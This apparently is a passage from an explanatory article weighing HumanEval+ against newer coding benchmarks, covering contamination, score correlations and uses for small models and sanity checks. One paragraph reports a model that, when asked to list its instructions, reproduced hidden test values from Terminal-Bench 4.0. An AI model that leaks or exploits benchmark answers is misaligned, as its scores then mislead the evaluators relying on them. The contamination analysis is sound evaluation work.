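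A harder benchmark is not necessarily a better predictor. BigCodeBench was far from saturated, with a top score of 54.2%, but its correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 0.28, about the same as for HumanEval+. LiveCodeBench's correlation was 0.73. BigCodeBench can also rank models differently from HumanEval. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the older base model has the lowest HumanEval score of the three compared (62.8%) but the highest BigCodeBench score (63.9%).

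Agent benchmarks also require skills that HumanEval does not test, such as using tools and recovering from errors. Qwen3's 3.4% may therefore reflect a lack of training as an agent more than poor programming. Kadam's results help with this question because they include new contest problems, which ask for a single program as HumanEval does:

| Model | HumanEval+ | New Codeforces problems | DeepSWE |
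|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 27.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 23.0% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |

On HumanEval+, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B differ by about half a problem. On the new contest problems they are 42 points apart, so experience with tools cannot be the whole explanation. The contest problems are both harder and newer, and this comparison does not separate the effects of difficulty and newness.

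HumanEval+ also tests only Python. *Multi-LCB* gives models the same contest problems in 12 languages. DeepSeek-R1 solved 66.3% of them in Python and 63.1% in Rust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% in Python but only 2.8% in Rust.

Newer benchmarks can become contaminated too. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires four-part harmony without specifying each voice's pitch range. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included the exact ranges that the hidden tests check. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included hidden rules of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A judge model identified these cases, so some may be wrong.

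### Where HumanEval+ is still useful

Small models still have room to improve on HumanEval+. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 34.1%, 70.1%, 71.3% and 78.0%. The model that scored 34.1% is clearly the weakest, but the two in the middle are only two problems apart.

The benchmark also works as a quick check that an evaluation is set up properly. In the results from Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 81.7% with 7 billion parameters, 59.8% with 14 billion and 86.6% with 32 billion. The dip is more likely to come from a fault in the prompt or the code extraction than from a lack of ability in the middle model. Developers can also run the benchmark after changing a model, since a sudden fall on easy problems is worth investigating. HumanEval+ Mini makes these checks faster.

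Controlled experiments need a fixed set of tasks, and *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses HumanEval as one. The researchers gave all 164 problems to each of 12 combinations of model and agent design, so results could be paired by problem. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) similarly uses 157 of the HumanEval+ problems, alongside tasks from MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

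Kadam's results suggest that contamination can distort such experiments even though the same model has seen the same problems under every condition. When Gemma 4 31B criticised and revised its own answers, its HumanEval+ score fell from 96.1% to 85.0%. On the new Codeforces problems, its score went from 27.7% to 26.2%, well within the margin of error. Several other techniques also led to large losses on HumanEval+ and none on new problems.

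One possible explanation is that the model had memorised the answers and revision disturbed them. Another is that a model at 96% has much more room to get worse than to improve. Kadam's data cannot separate the two. Either way, anyone who tested only on HumanEval+ would have concluded that self-revision seriously damages this model's code.

Kadam argues that HumanEval+ now serves only as a "legacy anchor" for comparisons with earlier work. Even that use is now doubtful, because a model from 2026 may have trained on problems that a model from 2021 had not. The case for retiring the benchmark is strongest for rankings of leading models, where the differences are too small to measure and the scores may reflect memorized solutions. In experiments, researchers can keep HumanEval+ and repeat the main comparison on problems published after the model's training cutoff.
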